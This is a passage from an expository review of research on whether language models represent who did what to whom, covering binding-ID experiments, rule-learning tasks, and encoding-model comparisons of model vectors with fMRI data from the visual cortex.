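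Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, describe a possibility between the two options. A network not designed to be logical might learn its own parts and rules, different from those of textbook logic. This difference might even make it a better model of people, because people tend to accept an invalid argument when they already believe its conclusion.

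Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum renewed the case for structured thought in 2023. They list six properties of a "language of thought": separate parts, roles that are independent of what fills them, predicates that apply to arguments, logical operators, abstract content, and usefulness in many kinds of inference. They argue that these properties occur together in human perception and reasoning, and in infants and animals. The list is more useful for testing than the original dilemma, because a model might have only some of the properties. The independence of roles from fillers is the easiest to test. A model with this property should represent the role of biter the same way whether a dog or a man does the biting.

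### Sentence vectors compared with the brain

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, tested whether models' sentence vectors separate such cases as the brain does. (This is James Fodor, not the Jerry Fodor of 1988.) Thirty people read 108 sentences in a brain scanner, most of them four times. The sentences formed six families of 18, each with a shared vocabulary. One family began with *The cameraman brought the equipment to the director*. Some versions added details or replaced a word, and others exchanged the roles, as in *The director brought the cameraman to the equipment*.

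The 108 sentences make 5,778 pairs, but only 918 are within a family. These are the real test because their shared vocabulary makes it hard to judge similarity from the words alone. The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare each model with activity in the brain's language network, controlling for differences in sentence length. They also had 486 other people rate how similar the sentences were in meaning.

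| Representation of a sentence | Correlation with the brain, 918 pairs | Correlation with people's ratings, 918 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Sentence vectors from transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each semantic role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative correlations come from how the researchers chose the sentences. Averaging the words gives a sentence and its role-swapped version nearly identical representations, while the brain's responses to the two were relatively different. The ranking of the averaged words, the transformers and the explicit-role model matched Fodor and colleagues' preregistered prediction. Across all 5,778 pairs, the transformers and the averaged words did about equally well, so a study without controlled sentences would not have shown the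 contrast.

It is less clear whether the result holds for language models in general. The transformer figure is an average over five systems: ERNIE 2.0, SentBERT, DefSent, AMRBart and an OpenAI embedding model. Their vectors are used mainly to compare or encode whole sentences, and none is a current chatbot. The researchers also tested Llama 3 8B layer by layer and found negative correlations from layer 4 onwards. But they had averaged its hidden states over all the tokens, as they had for ERNIE, and averaging would have removed any role information that the model had simply added to the words. DefSent, which uses a single summary token, was the only transformer without a negative correlation. That fits the idea that averaging hid the role information, but DefSent's correlation also turned negative once the researchers controlled for how similar the sentences looked on the screen.

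A more serious doubt is that people's own ratings correlated with the brain data at about zero. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, since agreement between two halves of the raters was 0.954. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed too much, as the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Whatever the reason, a poor match to the brain data hardly shows that a model lacks human-like meaning when human judgements of meaning also match the data poorly. When the models are compared with the ratings instead, the transformers do almost as well as the model with explicit roles. The transformers make role-swapped sentences too similar, while the explicit-role model makes them too different.

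The explicit-role model also depended on a transformer, GPT-4, which labelled the parts of each sentence with eight roles, such as agent, patient and location. The researchers then averaged static embeddings within each role and compared sentences role by role, using hand-set weights. A language model therefore supplied the role information that the transformers' sentence vectors seemed to lack. When the researchers asked GPT-4 how similar two sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method. A model can evidently work out roles that a sentence vector barely reflects, although these vectors came from other models and nobody examined GPT-4's own hidden states. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers encode semantic roles, but claim that the models do not combine roles and word meanings into one representation as the brain does.

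### Looking for roles within one model

*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast inside a single model. For each of 94 sentences, such as *The lawyer saved the author*, the researchers wrote a passive version that describes the same event (*The author was saved by the lawyer*) and a version with the roles reversed (*The author saved the lawyer*). In BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, the representation of the original was closer to that of the reversed sentence than to that of the passive one. People rated the original as more similar to the passive. The researchers took each representation from the hidden state at the full stop, or at BERT's summary token, so averaging across tokens cannot explain the result.

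A measure of overall similarity can miss a small role signal, because the passive also changes the word order and adds *was* and *by*. Denning and colleagues therefore used a classifier to look for the signal. They wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, including *The man gave the woman the milk* and *It was the woman who was given the milk by the man*. The classifier used the difference between two sentences' hidden states to predict whether the same person did the giving in both. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

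This classifier could have missed information in the hidden state. For example, one direction might have the value +1 when the man gives and −1 when the woman does. The difference between two sentences would then be 0 if the giver is the same, and either +2 or −2 if not. A linear classifier has only one boundary, so it cannot put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. It could separate the two cases only if the researchers always listed the reversed pairs in the same order. A probe that identifies the giver in a single sentence would avoid this problem. Testing that probe on people who were never givers in its training data would also show whether the role is represented independently of who fills it.

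The same kind of classifier did much better with BERT's attention, identifying matching givers with 79% accuracy from one of the model's 144 attention heads. For comparison, about 70% of people gave ratings that went in the right direction. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most constructions, wherever the giver appeared in the sentence. BERT therefore represented who did what to whom, but only weakly in its summary of the sentence. Neither the classifier's accuracy nor the attention pattern shows that BERT used this information.

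*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) fits subject, verb and object roles to a language model's hidden state at the full stop, then replaces a single subject or object in that state. If the roles are real parts of the state, the model should continue as if the text had named the new participant and leave everything else unchanged.

Results from one model may not hold for a larger one. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) studied four very small models, with 0.4 to 57 million parameters, and found units that respond selectively to semantic roles. Disabling the units that respond to agents made the smaller models perform worse but the larger ones perform better.

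### How models bind things in a text

The clearest evidence of binding comes from the hidden states of individual words. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA 30B short texts which placed, for example, Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries, and asked for each person's city. They proposed that the model marks things that belong together with a matching tag, which they called a *binding ID*. The tag is a vector that the model adds to the hidden state:

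$$h_{\text{Alice}}=f(\text{Alice})+b_{\text{person}}(1),\qquad h_{\text{France}}=f(\text{France})+b_{\text{country}}(1)$$

Bob and Thailand have the tags for 2. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

The researchers could not observe the tags directly, so they estimated the difference between tags 1 and 2. They averaged the states of the first country and of the second over many texts, then subtracted the first average from the second, which cancels out the particular countries. They did the same for people. Adding the difference to the first state and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags.

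| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either pair of tags made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping both pairs restored the right answers, which would be very unlikely if the intervention merely disrupted the model. Random vectors had almost no effect. The tags also worked when the researchers moved them between some quite different tasks, so they do not depend on particular people or countries. These results are good evidence against the objection that the parts of a distributed representation cannot cause anything.

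The texts in the previous experiment mentioned only two people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 items. They designed the test so that three possible mechanisms would give different answers. They give the model the text *Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea* and a question about Tim. They then replace the hidden state at the last token with one from a different text, in which Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann.

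| What the copied state carries | Answer it should produce |
|---|---|
| The position of the right clause (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

All three mechanisms affected the model's answers. Position determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list, but only about 20% of answers in the middle, where it often led the model to a neighbouring clause. The name and the pointer gave more precise signals there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a simple formula that predicted the model's answer probabilities with 95% agreement. A formula using only position reached 44%, less than the 50% reached by treating every answer as equally likely.

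In Fodor and Pylyshyn's kind of symbol system, the rule for finding what Ann loves would be equally precise for the first person in a list and the tenth. The models can link things to their attributes, but they do so less precisely as the list grows. That doesn't necessarily make them unlike people, who also remember the beginning and end of a list best.

Bindings sometimes have to change in the course of a text. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) told four Gemma and Llama models that box R contained a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, then told them to swap the contents of R and S. The models seemed to leave the original links in place and apply the swap only when a question arrived. In Gemma 2 9B, information about the sock went from its first mention in the text to the answer, without passing through an updated state for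 box R. 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, while random sets of the same size answered 34% correctly, about the same as guessing.

A probe for the contents of box R, applied just after the swap, could therefore fail even though the model would answer correctly a moment later. Similarly, in the sentences about lawyers and authors, the model may compute who saved whom only when later text requires it, so a probe at the full stop could miss the roles. This remains a guess, because Oh and Demberg studied swaps, not ordinary sentences, but adding a question after each sentence would be an easy way to test it.

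### Learning rules made of logical parts

Logical operators are another of the six properties on Quilty-Dunn's list. Loo and colleagues tested them with a task in which people learn the meaning of an invented word such as *wudsy*. The learner sees small sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, guesses which ones are wudsy, and then sees the right answers. The researchers gave models the same sequences as text. Of the 112 rules used as meanings, 34 needed only *and*, *or*, *not* and similar operators, as in "blue or small". The other 78 concerned relations among the objects in a set, as in "larger than a blue object", so the learner had to track which object had which role.

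In the first experiment, the researchers compared accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, by which point a learner has had time to find the rule.

| | GPT-4 | Gemma 7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about one object's features | 98.7% | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Rules about relations in the set | 73.7% | 78.4% | 79.2% |

A learner can get many labels right with the wrong rule, so the second experiment also asked GPT-4 to state its rule. The stated rule agreed with more than 95% of the labels GPT-4 gave. But by the end it was equivalent to the true rule in only 44% of the simpler cases and in none of the relational ones. A symbolic program with built-in logical operators found an equivalent rule in 82% and 23% of these cases, respectively. When the true rule was "same colour as another object", GPT-4's final rule was large circles, medium triangles and small circles that are not green.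 It had listed features of earlier examples and missed the relation. We don't know whether people do better, because the descriptions they gave in the original study were too vague to score.

The third experiment examined whether a model learns as people do, including their mistakes. The researchers trained Gemma 7B further on people's responses, then tested it on new sequences for the same rules. Its answers explained 85% of the variation in people's responses, more than the symbolic program did. A copy trained on the correct answers was more accurate but explained only 58%, so learning the rules does not fully account for the match with people. In the fourth experiment, the researchers left 20 rules out of the training, and the match on those rules was about as close. The match did not extend to two rules about having the majority or minority colour, which used ideas absent from the training.

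These results support Loo and colleagues' view that language models are serious candidates for explaining how people learn rules. But the further training adjusted about 2% of the parameters in a seven-billion-parameter model, which gave the model far more freedom to fit human data than the symbolic program had. Also, the evidence for logical parts is strong only for *and*, *or* and *not*. GPT-4 never stated the right rule for relations, which come closest to *dog bites man*. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well find rules that these missed.

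### Roles in pictures

A picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue cube beside a red sphere. Winoground, a test from 2022, made this kind of problem well known. Each item has two pictures and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. If *s*₁₂ is a model's score for how well caption 1 fits picture 2, the model gets the whole item right only if both correct matches score higher than both wrong ones:

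$$\min(s_{11},s_{22})>\max(s_{12},s_{21})$$

Random guessing succeeds one time in six, because there are six ways to pick the two highest of four scores and only one is correct. Choosing between two captions for a single picture is much easier, since guessing is right half the time. Results are therefore comparable only if they use the same scoring.

The low scores on Winoground came largely from systems like CLIP, which was trained to pick out a picture's caption from among the captions of other pictures. Those other captions seldom contain the same words, so CLIP could usually pick the right one without representing which object was red. CLIP also compresses a whole picture into one vector, which may not record which colour goes with which shape, just as a sum of word vectors doesn't record word order. Current vision-language models keep separate hidden states for different parts of a picture,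 so the old scores are a poor guide to what they can do.

The best recent evidence is indirect. The strongest models of late 2026 answered at least 96% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on one try, and many of the errors that remained across all the models were misjudged positions in pictures. Such an error might be a failure of binding or a failure to see the object clearly.

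A tester could separate recognition errors from binding errors by asking about the parts before asking about their roles. For a drawing of a man biting a dog, the model would first have to identify the figures and the action. A wrong answer about who is biting counts as a binding error only if the model gets these right. The tester also needs a drawing of a dog biting a man, and the same questions without any picture. Text describes dogs biting men far more often than men biting dogs, so a model that did not use the drawing could still answer correctly about the usual event.

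## Comparing models with brain activity

Looking at a photograph of a man walking a dog produces a pattern of brain activity, even if the viewer isn't asked any questions. Researchers compare such patterns with the vectors a language model computes for a description of the same scene. Most use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen across many thousands of small volumes of brain called *voxels*, each typically about two millimetres wide.

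Some studies apply representational similarity analysis, using the voxels of a brain region as coordinates. Others fit an *encoding model*, which is like a probe but predicts a voxel's response instead of a rating.

### How an encoding model works

To build an encoding model from captions, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Show people photographs in the scanner and estimate each voxel's response to each one.
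2. Give the language model a caption of each photograph and save the resulting vector.
3. For each voxel, use ridge regression to find the weights that best turn the vectors into responses.
4. Predict the responses to photographs that played no part in the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the real responses.

The same photograph never produces exactly the same response twice, so the score also needs a noise ceiling. Let σ be the spread of a voxel's true responses across photographs, divided by the spread of its noise. If the researcher averages *n* viewings of each photograph, the share of variance that any model could explain is

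$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1/n}$$

With three viewings, the ceiling is 75% for a voxel with σ = 1 and 11% for a voxel with σ = 0.2. A model that explains 8% of the variance in the second voxel is therefore performing well. Some studies instead measure how well one person's responses match the average of other people's. A model can exceed that standard because its weights are fitted to the person whose responses it predicts, so it can capture patterns that other people don't share.

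*Variance partitioning* measures what one model explains beyond another. Models *A* and *B* might both predict a voxel only because both distinguish animals from tools. The researcher fits one encoding model with *A*, one with *B* and one with both, and calculates

$$\text{unique}_A=R^2_{AB}-R^2_B,\qquad \text{shared}=R^2_A+R^2_B-R^2_{AB}$$

If *A* explains 20% of the variance, *B* explains 15%, and the two together explain 22%, then 7% is unique to *A*, 2% is unique to *B*, and they share 13%. The unique part depends on which model is used for comparison, so almost any model appears to make a unique contribution if the baseline is weak enough.

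### Captions and the sight of a scene

The best-known result of this kind comes from *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used brain recordings from eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes and reported whether they had seen each one before. Other people had written five captions for each photograph. MPNet, a text-only model, turned each caption into a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers averaged the five vectors for each photograph. They tested the encoding models on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen three times.

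The caption vectors predicted activity across much of the higher-level visual cortex, with accuracy close to the level of agreement between different people's brain responses. The researchers also used the fitted weights to predict responses to new sentences, such as "Man with a beard smiling at the camera" and "A view of a beautiful landscape". The predictions showed the expected contrast between areas that respond to people and areas that respond to places. The researchers chose these sentences by judgement, so this result is more an illustration than a test.

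To find out what in the captions mattered, they used representational similarity analysis to compare whole captions with several simpler descriptions:

- the kinds of object in the photograph, as plain labels or as word vectors;
- only the nouns of the captions, or only the verbs;
- all the words, each turned into a vector separately and then averaged.

Whole captions matched the brain better in every region, apart from a tie with the nouns in early visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges. The advantage over averaged words suggests that MPNet's vectors contain information that the separate words don't. That information can't be mainly word order, because scrambling the captions produced vectors that correlated at 0.91 with the originals and matched the brain about as well. Perhaps each word's meaning becomes clearer from the others, as *bat* does when it appears with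 *ball*.

Results from MPNet also don't isolate what a model can learn from predicting text, because its developers had further trained it to give similar vectors to different captions of the same photograph, including captions from the collection used in this study. The model received no images, but the paired captions provided information about which descriptions people give of the same scene.

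Doerig and colleagues trained networks to turn photographs into MPNet's caption vectors. These networks matched brain activity better than the caption vectors themselves did, and better than otherwise identical networks trained to label the objects in the photographs. Higher visual areas therefore seem to keep visual details that the captions omit and information that a list of objects omits.

### Concepts without captions

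In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Ningyu Xu's group predicted brain activity from LLaMA3-70B's hidden states for definitions of object categories. The brain recordings came from three people who had looked at 8,740 photographs of 720 categories. Each definition described a category rather than a particular photograph, and the group predicted each person's average response to all the photographs in that category. They tested the encoding model on categories it had not been trained on.

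The predictions were better than chance across the visual cortex, particularly in areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies, places or objects. They even worked to some extent in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Pencils look long and thin in most photographs, so a vector that identifies pencils also carries some information about edges. The V1 result therefore doesn't mean that V1 represents definitions.

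In variance partitioning, LLaMA3-70B explained considerably more variance than FastText, which added little of its own. LLaMA3-70B's unique contribution was modest when it was compared with a map built from people's odd-one-out choices, and was mostly in higher visual areas. The human map explained more unique variance in V1 and V2, the next visual area. The paper's printed formula for unique variance subtracts the wrong model's score, evidently by mistake.

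The maps built from the odd-one-out choices of GPT-3.5 and Gemini were also compared with brain activity from four of the eight people in the scene recordings. The human map and Gemini's matched brain activity more closely than GPT-3.5's, especially in areas selective for bodies, places and faces. Because the maps covered single objects and the photographs showed whole scenes, the researchers used CLIP, which had learned from images, to estimate where each scene would fall on each dimension. The result therefore shows that GPT-3.5's dimensions are useful for describing what these areas respond to, but not that GPT-3.5's own hidden states predict their activity.

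### People who read the captions

In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) tested people in place of a language model. Sixty-three participants arranged 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones lay close together, and did the same with captions of those photographs. The average photo and caption arrangements correlated at 0.781, but individual arrangements correlated at only 0.161, so much of the agreement appears only after averaging out individual differences.

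Both kinds of arrangement predicted activity in the visual cortex of eight other people who had looked at the photographs. The correlations peaked at 0.363 for arrangements of photographs and 0.353 for arrangements of captions. Caption arrangements still predicted this activity when the researchers used only those made by people who had not yet seen the photographs. In the variance partitioning, neither kind of arrangement made a unique contribution that was significant after correction for the number of locations tested.

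The participants may have pictured the scenes as they read, which would make their judgements of captions partly visual. But Simkova and colleagues point out that MPNet, which was trained only on text, showed a similar pattern. They did not scan anyone reading the captions, so the study shows that descriptions preserve much of how scenes resemble one another, but it does not show that reading and seeing produce the same brain activity.

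### Does predicting the brain mean resembling it?

An encoding model can predict brain activity well using only a small part of the information in a vector. Suppose a voxel responds to food, and one direction in MPNet's 768-dimensional vector separates food from everything else. Ridge regression can put most of its weight on that direction and predict the voxel's response, even if the other directions have no counterpart in the brain. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) explains that successful prediction shows the information is accessible, but not which components carry it.

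This flexibility made a large difference in the comparison of odd-one-out maps. GPT-3.5's map reached about 60% of the human map's score with representational similarity analysis, which cannot reweight the dimensions, and 90% with encoding models, which can.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, which compared 47 vision models with brain recordings from ten people watching short videos. Under linear prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did, although the models' designs and training differed widely. The researchers then applied a stricter test, checking whether the models reproduced each visual region's pattern of similarity to other regions, which is much the same from person to person. No model reproduced these patterns as well as another brain did,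 and some of the models that had predicted best did badly. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can be a good tool for predicting a region's activity without being a good model of how the region works. They did not test language models, but the same fitting method would also allow a language model to predict a region well without working as the region does.

Weak controls can also inflate a score, especially when people listen to continuous speech. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) cites work by Hadidi and colleagues, who found that shuffling moments between the training and test sets strongly affects the result. Neighbouring moments share a topic and slow changes in the brain signal, so shuffling can put near-copies of the test items into the training set. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) made 414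 comparisons on recordings of natural language listening. Language-model features beat a simple baseline in 196 of them, but in none did they also beat the strictest controls, which included random features and the model's own features shifted in time. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with the brain, so the result is weak evidence against language models in general, but it does show how easily a lenient baseline can mislead.

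### A shared world as the explanation

Caption vectors might match activity in the visual cortex simply because both reflect the same world, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes for vision and language models.

*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with macaques, which have no language, as well as people. The study used models trained only on images and models trained only on text to predict the brain responses of four people and six macaques to the same 1,000 photographs. The text-only models received captions of the photographs.

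| Brain area | Image-only models | Text-only models |
|---|---|---|
| People, higher visual areas | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaques, higher visual areas | 0.441 | 0.338 |
| People, early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 |
| One macaque, early visual cortex | 0.341 | 0.107 |

Text-only models predicted activity in higher visual areas about as well in macaques as in people. Macaques cannot silently caption photographs, so captioning is not needed to explain the result, although Doerig's group could not rule it out for their participants. Conwell and colleagues then partitioned the variance in people's higher visual areas among macaque activity, the best image model and the best text model. Of the variance that the three explained in total, 67% was shared by macaque activity and at least one of the models, 18.4% was explained by the image model alone and 14.6% by the text model alone. If language had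 reshaped human vision in ways that text models capture, the text model alone should have explained more than the image model alone.

People and monkeys may still sort the world differently. *How monkeys carve up the visual world* describes experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which monkeys learned to sort pictures into groups. The monkeys' choices most resembled those of networks trained on images alone, while people's were closer to those of networks trained to match images with language. Monkeys could apply a rule about indoor and outdoor scenes to new pictures, but not one about Eastern and Western cultural objects. The overall prediction scores would not reveal this behavioural difference between the species.

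### When the words do most of the work

A model can score well on ordinary photographs and stories without representing how the things in them are related, because knowing which things are present already reveals most of what is going on. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that static FastText vectors predicted brain activity as well as or better than mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, in three languages. FastText did worse than the language models in the studies by Doerig's and Ningyu Xu's groups, so the value of context depends on the models and the stimuli. The brain study of role-swapped sentences reduced the influence of word content by comparing sentences with a shared vocabulary.

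How well a text-only model predicts brain activity also depends on the content of the captions. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues, in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, replaced the human captions of 906 photographs with captions written by vision-language models, then turned all the captions into vectors with five text-only models. The machine-written captions predicted brain activity better, and the best of them did almost as well as features computed from the photographs. In body-selective areas, for example, the estimated correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.37. The text-only models had not changed, so the improvement came from the captions, most of which were more detailed. A high score therefore partly reflects the work of the person or model that looked at the photograph and described it.

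The same study found that models trained to produce vectors for whole texts scored higher than GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, which were trained to predict the next word. A high score for the first kind of model is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot's hidden states.

### What brain data can add

When a model gives a wrong answer, brain recordings can help locate where its representations differ from people's. LLaMA3-70B's odd-one-out errors were worst where people had relied on colour or texture, and it predicted brain activity less well than the human map did, mainly in early visual areas. Together, these findings suggest that the model lacks visual detail, and make it less likely that it merely answers in an unusual way.

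Recordings can also show whether a brain region responds to a concept in the same way however people encounter it. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) used recordings of people who were shown the same concepts in sentences, in groups of related words and in pictures. Language models predicted a voxel's responses better when those responses were more consistent across the three formats. This held even in a region that processes vision but not language, where prediction quality correlated at 0.33 with consistency across formats and at only 0.01 with how selectively a voxel responded to language. A voxel with little noise tends to be both more consistent and easier to predict, so the comparison is most convincing among voxels with similar noise ceilings. With that control, the method comes closer to testing the idea of a hub that serves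 several senses than recordings of ordinary picture viewing do.

To test for structure, researchers would need pairs of drawings that show the same participants in swapped roles, such as a dog biting a man and a man biting a dog. They could scan people looking at many such pairs and fit the encoding model to other scenes. They would then test whether the difference between the two caption vectors predicts the difference between the two brain responses. Averaged word vectors would predict no difference, so any successful prediction would have to come from how the model combines the words.
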